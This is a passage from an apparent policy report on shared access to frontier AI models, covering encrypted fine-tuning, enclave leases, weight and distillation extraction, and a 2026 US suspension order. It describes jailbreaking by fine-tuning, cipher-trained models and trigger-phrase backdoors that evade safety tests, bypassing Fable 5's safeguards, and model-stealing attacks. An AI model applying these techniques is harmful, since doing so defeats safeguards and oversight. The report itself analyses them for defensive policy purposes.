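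The supplier never sees the training data, and the original experiments gave results comparable to ordinary fine-tuning on several tasks. *ScaleOT* (2024) requires the trained layers to work better in the full model than in the emulator, and about as well as if they had been trained on the full model. Without the first property, Japan has no reason to return the layers. The quality of the emulator is a difficult compromise, because a more faithful emulator gives better gradients but is also a better substitute for the original. *GradOT* (2025) tries to ease this conflict with a compression method designed to preserve the gradients.

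Offsite tuning gives away too much for a joint project. The emulator of the illustrative model would be a readable file of about 330 gigabytes that nobody could take back. The recipient also gets the early layers, which were especially hard to replace in the model-splitting experiments. A state with those layers and a working approximation of the middle layers would have a good starting point for rebuilding the model.

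### Training under MPC and FHE

Cryptographic training can hide the data without trusted hardware, but so far only for small models. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million weights, entirely on secret shares. One party held the training examples and the other received the finished adapter. Teaching the model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones took 2.5 hours over a fast local network, and each party exchanged 3.9 terabytes. Accuracy was 86.4 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent for the same training without encryption. On three other tasks, encryption lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points.

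Errors do more harm in training than in answering questions, because an error in one training step affects every later one. MPC's most efficient rounding method occasionally produces enormous errors. Xie and colleagues' software detects them from the size of the gradient and skips those steps, without either party learning which ones. It skipped about 10 per cent of steps on short texts and half on the longest. Without this safeguard, accuracy on one task fell from 65.7 to 52.7 per cent, close to guessing.

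Xie and colleagues also showed why the whole calculation must stay hidden. Some earlier systems let the data owner see intermediate results during training. Using these results from a single batch of 32 examples, the researchers built a copy of the secret adapter that gave the same answer as the original on 99.2 per cent of test inputs.

The base model was public, so the data owner could run the first 16 of its 24 layers alone, without encryption. Japan couldn't do this with a secret model. Even without the extra traffic for secret base weights, customising the illustrative model would be impractical. The film-review training exchanged about 41 megabytes per token, not counting the updates to the adapter. Scaled up to the illustrative model's number of layers and width, this becomes about 8 gigabytes per token. At 10 gigabits per second, one pass through 10 million tokens, or roughly a hundred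 novels, would take about two years.

FHE has similar problems. In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025), the client encrypts its intermediate values, the server multiplies them by the base weights, and the client decrypts the products and does everything else, including the adapter's calculations. One training step with 16 tokens took almost 58 minutes for Llama-3.2-1B on a laptop GPU. At that speed, 2,500 steps would take about 100 days, although more servers could share the work.

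Accuracy looks promising, but the evidence is limited. After 2,500 training steps without encryption, the 8-bit arithmetic needed for FHE gave a perplexity of 1.2391, compared with 1.2381 for ordinary arithmetic. Frery and colleagues compared encrypted and unencrypted training for only the first five steps, where the errors were nearly identical.

This protocol protects the client's data and adapter, but it can't protect the base model from the client. If Japan sends a list with 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, the decrypted product is one column of the weight matrix. With 16,384 such lists, each with the 1 in a different position, Japan could recover a whole matrix of the illustrative model to within rounding error. Hiding the base model would require keeping the intermediate results encrypted so that Japan couldn't read them either, and Frery and colleagues consider fully encrypted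 training too computationally demanding at present for large models.

### Changes that adapters can't make

Japan might want to add a component that reads radar images, compress the model to run on a ship, or search its weights for hidden behaviour. With a plaintext copy, Japanese engineers could try all of this without asking permission. Adapters are much less flexible because they only adjust existing matrices.

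Approved enclave software could do some of this customisation. A compression program could store each weight in four bits instead of eight and encrypt the smaller file for an enclave on the ship. An inspection program could run test prompts, measure activity in selected layers and return a short report. If each report were limited to 1 megabyte, a program designed to leak the weights would need a million reports to export the full terabyte of weights.

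Open-ended research would be much slower because researchers often choose their next experiment after seeing the last result, and at least six states in the joint project would have to review each new program. Adding a radar component would also require new software to run the changed model. Engineers would have less information because, as Asad and Grunseid note, protected mode disables detailed GPU profiling to prevent leaks. An enclave could therefore support a set of agreed changes, but it would not give researchers the freedom they would have with a plaintext copy.

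### Safeguards and secret training data

Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents. This removed most of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary training data also weakened refusals, though less. Suppliers therefore have good reason to screen the training data and test the customised model, but a state that wants to train on classified documents can't show them to the supplier.

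An enclave could run the checks for both sides. The supplier would send it a screening program and a secret set of test requests, and Japan would send its data. The enclave would screen the data, train the adapter and run the tests. If the data and adapter passed, it would sign a statement containing hashes of both. The enclaves that run the model would accept only adapters with such a statement, so Japan couldn't use an altered adapter. The supplier would see the result without reading Japan's data, and Japan couldn't train the adapter on the test requests.

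Even a pass or fail result can reveal one side's secrets to the other. The supplier could add a rule that rejects any data mentioning a particular submarine, then learn from the result whether Japan's files mention it. Japan could submit many slightly different adapters to work out what the tests look for. The two sides would have to review the screening program together and limit the number of attempts. If the program uses a neural network, reading its code won't reveal what it rejects, so Japan might insist on a public network that it can test beforehand.

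The checks could also miss deliberate deception. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues taught GPT-4 to read and write in a cipher, using training examples that each looked harmless. The model then acted on 99 per cent of harmful requests written in the cipher, while ordinary safety tests found nothing wrong. An adapter can also behave normally until a prompt contains a secret phrase, and tests without the phrase will probably miss this. Japan has the same concern about a supplier that trains the adapter, and Jin and colleagues' spot checks could help there because they examine the training itself, whereas behavioural tests cover only known kinds of attack.

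Some disputes are about policy rather than detection. An air force might want help choosing targets, which a supplier's civilian rules would forbid. The states would need to agree on military exceptions before anyone could write a test for them. A supplier that approved each use separately would learn much of what the recipient was trying to keep secret.

### What a recipient keeps after a cutoff

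If the supplier cut Japan off, Japan would still have its training data and its own tests. It might also have the adapter, but an adapter is a set of corrections to particular weights, so it can't be used by itself. If a weight in the original model is 4 and the adapter adds 3, the customised weight is 7. In another model, the weight in the same position might be −2 and do something unrelated, so adding 3 would be as likely to harm the model as to improve it. If the other model has a different width, the adapter won't fit.

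Commercial customers face this problem whenever a supplier retires a model. OpenAI runs fine-tuned models only until it retires their base model. It set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several other models, and recommended newer base models as replacements. Customers who switch have to customise the new model separately.

The data is therefore more valuable to Japan than the adapter. Japan could use the same examples to train an adapter for an open-weight model and test it regularly, which would give it a weaker but working fallback. It would have to do this before a cutoff to avoid an interruption, and repeat the training when a better open model came out.

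After hosted fine-tuning, the supplier still has the base model and Japan's adapter, so it could keep running the customised model for itself. The adapter might also contain details memorised from Japan's data. If the adapter existed only in an enclave that Japan controlled, as in Cai and colleagues' design, Japan could erase it when cooperation ended.

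## What recipients can copy from a model's answers

After a cutoff, Japan would also still have every answer the model had given it, as ordinary text that it could use to train its own model. Protecting the weights with enclaves, secret sharing or FHE doesn't prevent this, because the user still has to receive a readable answer. Once Japan has trained that model, the supplier can't undo the training by refusing further answers.

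*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes fidelity, which means matching the original model on every input, from accuracy, which means doing about as well on a particular kind of task. Recovering all the weights would give fidelity, but there is no known way to recover all of a large language model's weights from its answers. Accuracy is much easier to achieve and is enough for a recipient that only wants a useful model.

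### Recovering the weights exactly

In a simple enough network, an outsider can calculate the weights from the outputs. Suppose a network takes one number, x, computes 3x − 6 and replaces negative results with zero. Its output stays at 0 until x reaches 2, then rises by 3 each time x increases by 1. The slope gives the 3, and multiplying it by the value of x where the rise begins gives the 6. Researchers have extended this idea to somewhat deeper networks of the same kind.

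Carlini and colleagues explain why these methods failed on commercial language models. Users can send only whole tokens, so they can't adjust an input slightly and see how the output changes. The models are also far larger, contain parts such as attention that the methods couldn't handle, and give outputs of limited precision.

Newer work covers some of those parts. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) describes an attack that recovers a working equivalent of a complete layer, including attention. But the attacker knows the architecture in advance, and the layer lacks positional encoding, which normally gives a model the order of the tokens. The illustrative model, by contrast, has 100 layers in sequence, and its users see only the words from the last one. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), a theoretical study of the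 same problem, describes its setting as simplified and without immediate implications.

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits of information, and a terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. If the weights can't be compressed, even a perfect method would need at least 480 billion tokens of answers to recover all of them.

### Recovering the final layer

Carlini and colleagues recovered part of several commercial models. They targeted the final layer, which turns the model's internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the list has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens. The first two tokens' scores are the two numbers, and the third token's score is their sum. One prompt might give scores of 3, 5 and 8, and another 4, 1 and 5. An outsider who sees enough of these scores can notice that the third is always the sum of the first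 two, and conclude that the model's width, the length of its internal list, is two. The outsider can also work out the layer's weights from this pattern, except for the choice of coordinates.

Commercial interfaces didn't show all the scores, but some showed probabilities for the top five tokens and let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could reconstruct all the scores by pushing a few tokens at a time into the top five. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the final layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

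OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers have since restricted access to token probabilities. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than the final layer. In the illustrative model, with a vocabulary of 100,000, that layer would have 1.6 billion weights, or 0.16 per cent of the total. A joint project could avoid most of this risk by approving only enclave software that returns plain text and doesn't let users adjust token scores. Some users would lose a convenient way to control the format of answers.

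### Training a second model on the answers

Distillation doesn't require any of the original weights. Japan would send the shared model many prompts, save the answers and train a second model, called the student, to produce similar ones. The student would usually be an open-weight model that already works reasonably well.

A narrow project may need only a few thousand answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. After translation, these became 10,750 examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Broader training takes much more. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that a fine-tuning set usually has around a million prompts. The set for Olmo 3, an open model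 he worked on, came to 20 billion tokens.

How much ability carries over depends on the task. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 3 billion weights on the answers of a teacher with 7 billion. On school maths problems, the teacher scored 87 per cent and the student 57. On competition problems, the teacher scored 62 per cent and the student 15. The student's scores include whatever it could do before this training, and both models are far smaller than leading models.

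*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which stronger teacher models eventually made a student model worse when the student's size and training budget stayed the same. A state with a large AI programme could therefore probably copy more from the same answers than a state with a small one.

Distillation also supplies less of a finished model's ability than it used to. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a developer at the AI company Zyphra writes that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point, and that the bigger gains come from reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions software can check. Lambert agrees, and thinks distillation is most useful when a developer enters a new field. Japan would still need its own chips and engineers to turn the saved answers into a strong model.

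A recipient would keep what it learned from the model's answers, and the supplier couldn't control how it used that knowledge. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Chinese military researchers trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Cutting off access prevents only further copying. When Anthropic released a new model during one company's distillation campaign, the company redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which a state that has lost access can't do.

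### The dispute over Chinese models

That campaign is part of a wider dispute. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April, the White House's Michael Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

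In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the ministry describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Chinese officials had made a similar defence in private talks in Chengdu in July, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

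China is right that distillation is a standard technique. Anthropic itself says that leading developers routinely distil their own models, and Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal. But that doesn't excuse using fraudulent accounts, and both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their outputs to train competing models.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax got 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, enough to improve a model meaningfully. He considered DeepSeek's share negligible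 and didn't think distillation was crucial to the companies' progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback for some labs.

None of these sources is neutral. American companies want protection from competitors, people close to Chinese developers want credit for their work, and Lambert has built models with synthetic data. The agencies may have secret evidence, but some of what they published is doubtful. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later. They also say Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to have had an effect. The evidence for large-scale distillation is strong, but the claim that it is the main cause of China's progress is much less certain. Testing that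 claim would require training the same model with and without the American outputs.

### Hiding or altering the answers

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is especially useful for training a student model, so OpenAI and Anthropic show users summaries instead. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine defences on 10,000 prompts. Removing the reasoning lowered a student's score on competition maths from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent but didn't harm its programming. Paraphrasing the answers, shortening them or replacing up to 30 per cent with wrong ones barely affected either skill.

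Jiang's maths scores show how badly a defence can damage a student model, but not necessarily how much the student learned from distillation. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) found that the same model scored 71.2 per cent on that test before any training. They also showed that hiding the reasoning is a weak defence. They generated plausible reasoning from a commercial OpenAI model's answers and summaries, and students trained on it improved substantially. Hiding the reasoning also withholds it from honest users who may need it, such as a tax office that has to explain how it reached a decision.

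Other defences change the model's choice of words. Antidistillation sampling favours words that should make a student worse. Product of experts avoids words that the teacher considers much more likely than a small model does. Allouah and colleagues tested both on school maths, first with a student that learned equally from every answer and then with one that gave more weight to the most useful answers:

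| Defence | Teacher's score | Student, equal weights | Student, selective weights | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Against the selective student, both defences lowered the teacher's score by almost as many points as the student's. Libon and colleagues weakened antidistillation sampling even more simply, by deleting repetitive passages from the answers before training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting the reasoning also harmed more capable students. But Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can make the reasoning much less useful to readers.

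These defences are also expensive. If hardware needs rise in line with generation time, a fleet of 27,500 GPUs would need 17,600 more to run product of experts, which would cost $880 million. Enclave protection with a 3 per cent overhead adds $43 million.

The US agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. This would be a poor way to treat a partner state, which needs to trust the answers it gets. It would also be hard to do secretly in a joint project, because the members review the enclave's software.

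### Monitoring and limits for a recipient state

Anthropic looks for patterns of use that suggest distillation, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts, even if each prompt looks harmless. Investigators can then use payment methods and other account data to identify who is behind the accounts. This works only if the supplier can see the traffic, and a state with private access would not allow that.

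The enclave could run the monitoring program itself and report only suspicious patterns. But a tax office that processes millions of similar forms would also send repetitive prompts, and someone might have to read confidential files to distinguish its work from distillation. The program would also need to combine requests from different departments, since a state could spread its distillation across them. Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling users' queries can create significant privacy risks.

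The volume of queries is no easier to use to tell copying from ordinary use. Google cited an attack that involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to the publication Lawfare. If a million Japanese civil servants each asked the shared model 20 questions a day, they would send 20 million queries in a day. That is more than the 16 million exchanges in all the campaigns that Anthropic reported, although those exchanges were probably longer.

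At 500 tokens per answer, the civil servants would receive 10 billion tokens a day, or 2.5 trillion over 250 working days. A training set of 20 billion tokens would be two days' output. To keep Japan below that amount for a year, the members would have to limit each civil servant to 80 tokens a day, or about 60 words. The limit would also have to cover all of Japan's enclaves together, or Japan could get around it by running more of them. Output limits could therefore work for a small pilot project, but not for a government that relies on the model every day.

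Japan might not even need to send special prompts, because its government's daily work would supply millions of good ones. Lambert says that finding good prompts is often the hardest part of building a training set. Japan could save the answers as ordinary records and decide years later to train on them, when the supplier could no longer do anything about it.

The members could instead agree to allow some distillation. Each state might train a fallback model for its own public services, declare it to the others and promise not to export it. Watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's answers, could help the members identify an undeclared student model. But the members would first need access to that model, which a state could keep on a closed military network.

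## Hosted access and possession as guarantees against cutoff

A student model would make a cutoff less damaging, but most states would rather keep using the original. The project's two aims conflict here, because if the members can cut Japan off for attacking foreign hospitals, they can also cut it off over a fishing dispute. The enclave's software can check whether enough members signed a renewal, but not why the others refused. The members could agree on a list of permitted reasons for refusing, but they could also ignore it.

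Only possession, meaning plaintext weights and the hardware to run them, would free Japan from this risk, but it would also make revocation impossible.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of vetted organisations for finding flaws in their own software.

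Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, but its older models stayed available.

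The letter didn't specify the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It objected that such a narrow finding didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

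The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the order probably relied on a 2018 export control law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends such letters about chip exports to China, but had never sent one this broad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that neither the law nor the regulations establish that giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it.

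Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers suspected the order was punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Nobody has shown this, but if it were true, foreign customers would have lost access because of a dispute they had no part in.

### An uneven return

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these partners were over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

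Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also flags more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models so that officials could test them before release.

Mythos 5 took much longer to reach users abroad. The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The delay was due partly to the order and partly to months of negotiation between Anthropic and the EU over the terms. Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations that apply.

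The US government also influenced access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company initially limited to partners the government had approved. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

### How Europe and India responded

The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (15 June 2026) called the suspension an unprecedented step towards making such cutoffs normal. It cited Adobe's 2019 suspension of its services in Venezuela after a US executive order, and US sanctions that cut off a French judge at the International Criminal Court from American digital services. The Council wants Europe to build its own leading models. It warned that hosting American services on French soil might help France in negotiations but wouldn't prevent a cutoff.

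Politicians in several countries drew similar conclusions. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, who wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with countries such as Canada and Australia. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, was more sceptical of a race with the United States. She suggested that Europe develop smaller, more efficient models and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost.

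Many companies were reluctant to give up American technology. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that the German software company SAP thought fully local infrastructure might be "neither feasible nor desirable", and that the carmakers Volvo and Stellantis had also raised concerns. Siemens and Renault use American, European and Chinese models side by side. This protects them better than using several American suppliers would, because one order from Washington could cover every American supplier.

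In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) argues that Europeans overreacted. He sees the order as a hasty response to a security report, and notes that the White House has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies. This seems a fair reading of the motive, but a hospital that loses its model for 18 days has the same problem whether or not Washington meant to coerce anyone.

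Reiners also thinks the United States should guarantee its allies access. The EU's most senior digital official asked for such a guarantee when he went to Washington to join Pax Silica, a US-led alliance for AI supply chains, but didn't get one. A senior Indian official, however, told Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, that American officials had assured India that technology, once provided, would not be cut off. A spoken assurance has some diplomatic value, but it wouldn't keep a model running after an order like the one in June.

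### Who can stop the model

The technical arrangements offer different degrees of protection. The table ranks them from the recipient's point of view, using the nine-member project and a quorum of six:

| Arrangement | Who can stop the model | What they have to do | How soon it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign hosting | The supplier or the host state | Switch it off | At once |
| Local machines, supplier's keys, weekly lease | The supplier, or its government | Not renew | Within 7 days |
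| Local machines, quorum keys, weekly lease | Any four members | Not renew | Within 7 days |
| Local machines, quorum keys, one-year lease | Any four members | Not renew | Within a year |
| Possession | No other state, short of force or sabotage | Attack the machines | Depends on the attack |

Moving the machines to Japan gains the country up to a week, but it also makes a cutoff easier in one way, because a lease ends if an official leaves a form unsigned, whereas someone has to decide to switch off a hosted service. The supplier could then blame a technical fault or a backlog. The quorum makes this harder because four governments would have to fail to sign in the same week.

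Longer leases give Japan more protection against a short suspension. Suppose Japan renews its lease only on the day it expires, and the supplier's government imposes an 18-day ban, like the one in June, that is equally likely to start on any day. The chance that the lease expires during the ban is 18 divided by the length of the lease in days, which is 60 per cent for a 30-day lease, 20 per cent for a 90-day lease and about 5 per cent for a one-year lease.

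Frequent renewal protects against cutoff even better. If Japan renews a 30-day lease every week, it always has at least 23 days left, so it would get through an 18-day ban without an interruption. But if Japan started using the model to attack hospitals, the other members would have to wait at least 23 days for it to stop working. The lease therefore has to be longer than a typical political dispute but shorter than the time members could tolerate serious misuse, and there may be no such length.

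### Votes to renew and votes to revoke

The voting rule matters as much as the length of the lease. Suppose Japan, South Korea, Germany, Canada and Australia share a model, and Japan runs a copy in its own data centre. Under a renewal rule, Japan's copy keeps running only if three of the five states vote for it. Any three states can therefore cut Japan off by refusing. If Germany, Canada and Australia refuse, Japan and South Korea have only two of the three votes needed.

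Under a revocation rule, the copy keeps running until three states vote to stop it, so any three states can protect Japan by refusing to vote that way. If Japan, South Korea and Australia refuse, Germany and Canada can't stop the copy.

When all five states take a side, the two rules give the same result, because one side always has at least three votes. They differ when some states say nothing:

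| For Japan | Against Japan | Silent | Three votes to renew | Three votes to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Runs | Runs |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | Stops | Stops |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Stops | Runs |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Stops | Runs |

Some governments are likely to stay silent in a real dispute. One may be in the middle of an election, and another may not want to offend either side. Japan would have to win over these states under the renewal rule, but its opponents would have to do so under the revocation rule.

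With larger quorums, the choice between voting to renew access and voting to revoke it matters even when every state votes. Any four of nine members can cut Japan off if renewal needs six votes, but any four can protect it if revocation needs six. Japan would prefer the revocation rule, while a supplier worried about misuse would prefer the renewal rule.

### Whether hardware can enforce a revocation rule

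Enclave leases already enforce a renewal rule. Under a revocation rule, the enclave would instead run the model until it received three signed votes to stop. Japan could keep the model running indefinitely by unplugging the network cable to block those votes.

The enclave could instead require a newly signed statement that no revocation has passed each week. But whoever signs it could stop the model by withholding a signature. If three of the five states have to sign, this is the same as the renewal rule. A satellite broadcast has the same weakness. Because Japan could shield the receiver, the enclave would have to stop whenever it lost the signal, so the broadcaster could cut Japan off by stopping the transmission.

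The members can come close to a revocation rule by lowering the number of signatures needed for renewal. In the nine-member project, the first decryption could still require approval from six members, while renewing a lease would require only four signatures. The model would then stop only if six members withheld their signatures. Each member could also run a server that signs every week unless its government intervenes, so governments would have to act to cut Japan off. The servers would need to be in the members' own capitals, because Japan could make any server on its own territory keep signing.

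A public blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain, could do the signing instead. The members would use it to record votes to revoke, and the enclave would stop unless it kept receiving recent entries. Japan couldn't hide a vote without also blocking the entries that keep its model running, and no small group of members could stop the model by doing nothing. But the project would have to trust the strangers who run the blockchain, anyone who could disrupt it could stop the model, and the enclave's software would have to reject forged records.

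None of these rules limits the chip maker's power over certificates or stops Japan from breaking the enclave.

### What possession does not secure

A state that holds plaintext weights can run the model regardless of any vote. Some states already hold such weights because several Chinese developers publish theirs. Fortune (2026) noted that the June order could make these models more attractive abroad. Reiners considers them comparable to American models and much cheaper to run, though others judge them to be further behind.

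Possession still leaves a state dependent on foreign chips. Suppose Japan runs the model on 1,000 GPUs, and 5 per cent of them fail each year, a rate chosen for illustration. Japan would need 250 spares over five years, which would cost $12.5 million at $50,000 each, and it could afford to buy them in advance. But serving twice as many users would require another 1,000 GPUs, which the United States could refuse to sell. Buying elsewhere may not help, since Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that US rules also apply to some chip-making equipment built in other countries.

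Electricity is easier to secure, because 1,000 GPUs need only about 2 megawatts, at 2 kilowatts each including cooling, and Japan can supply that itself. A model also needs no fuel from its maker, unlike the American-built reactors at Tarapur in India, whose fuel became the subject of a long dispute.

Japan would also have to maintain the model without the supplier's help. Attackers keep finding flaws in the software that runs models and new ways around their safeguards. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before its release, and still needed a new filter within weeks. Japan would need engineers who can do similar work, and they are scarce outside the leading companies.

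Finally, having the weights of one model doesn't entitle a state to the next. Mythos 5.2 was available by November, so a state that had obtained the weights of Mythos 5 in June would have been behind within five months. A recipient that wants each new version has to stay on good terms with the supplier, so the supplier keeps some influence even over a state that it can no longer cut off from the older model.

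### Managed reliance on American exports

Leicht, who writes on AI policy for middle powers, thinks these countries should import leading models rather than try to build them. He argues that they lack the capital, energy, chips and talent to catch up, and that a national project could waste years before anyone admitted it had failed. With Sam Winter-Levy, Liam Patell and Sarosh Nagar, he also wrote a report for the Foundation for American Innovation on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies.

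Leicht distinguishes three risks for importers. A supplier might raise prices or offer a worse product, which a state can counter by making it easy to switch suppliers. It might ration access when computing power is scarce, and a state can limit the damage by using suppliers in several countries and building data centres at home. Or it might cut the state off completely, which Leicht considers unlikely because a cutoff would destroy the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business abroad for a long time.

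His main remedy is for states to host or help pay for data centres in return for the developer's guarantee of service to their governments and companies. For the worst case, he recommends secure national data centres for the most sensitive uses and a weaker allied developer, such as France's Mistral, as a fallback.

The June order counts against part of this argument. Washington cut off its allies despite the damage to its reputation, and a contract with Anthropic wouldn't have helped them, because the company had to obey the government. But the order lasted only 18 days. Before the government lifted it, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* predicted that access would probably return, partly because the order also excluded foreign employees American labs depend on. Leicht's fallback would have been useful during those 18 days if users had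 already tested it.

Leicht also says that states can't stockpile AI capability. This is true of hosted access, which ends when the service does. A state can store plaintext weights on a disk, but it needs computing power to run them, so a stockpile would have to include chips.

### The case for a joint developer

Like Abecassis and colleagues, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, want mid-sized states to build leading models together. They argue that a partnership would guarantee access and also give members a say in how the developer trains and tests the models. Even permanent access to someone else's model gives no such influence.

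They acknowledge that Europe has far less computing power for AI than the United States. Newer training methods let data centres in several countries work on one model, but nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising of these at the largest scale. Pooling Europe's chips also doesn't increase their number. The evidence therefore better supports a joint model somewhat behind the leading ones than one that matches them. Such a model could still serve as the fallback that Leicht recommends.

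A joint developer would also have to decide who can stop the model. A partnership of democracies might handle disputes over access better than a single supplier, but what happens when some members stay silent would still depend on the voting rule.

### Why suppliers want to keep control

Suppliers can't control who ends up with the weights or how anyone uses them, which is a serious reason to refuse to give recipients possession. A recipient could remove the safeguards, spies could steal the file, or a less friendly government could inherit it after an election or a coup. For a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, these risks resemble those of exporting weapons technology. The supplier also has to decide before it knows how dangerous the model will be.

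The American position is less consistent than this argument. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, from Consensus Drift, describes a US export programme offering buyers AI infrastructure and models under their own control, even as the Commerce Department was ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign access. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, the State Department's Jacob Helberg argues that countries pursuing digital sovereignty are marching into the past. A leaked State Department letter warned 35 partner nations that they couldn't join both American and Chinese AI initiatives, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*. That condition concerns alliances rather than misuse, so it gives recipients reason to suspect that a supplier would use revocation for purposes beyond safety.

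Published rules would help separate the two. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls for shared standards that specify who can access a model and what triggers a security review. Members of a joint project could require a state that wants to revoke access to present its evidence to the others first. They could still vote for political reasons, but they would have to do so openly.

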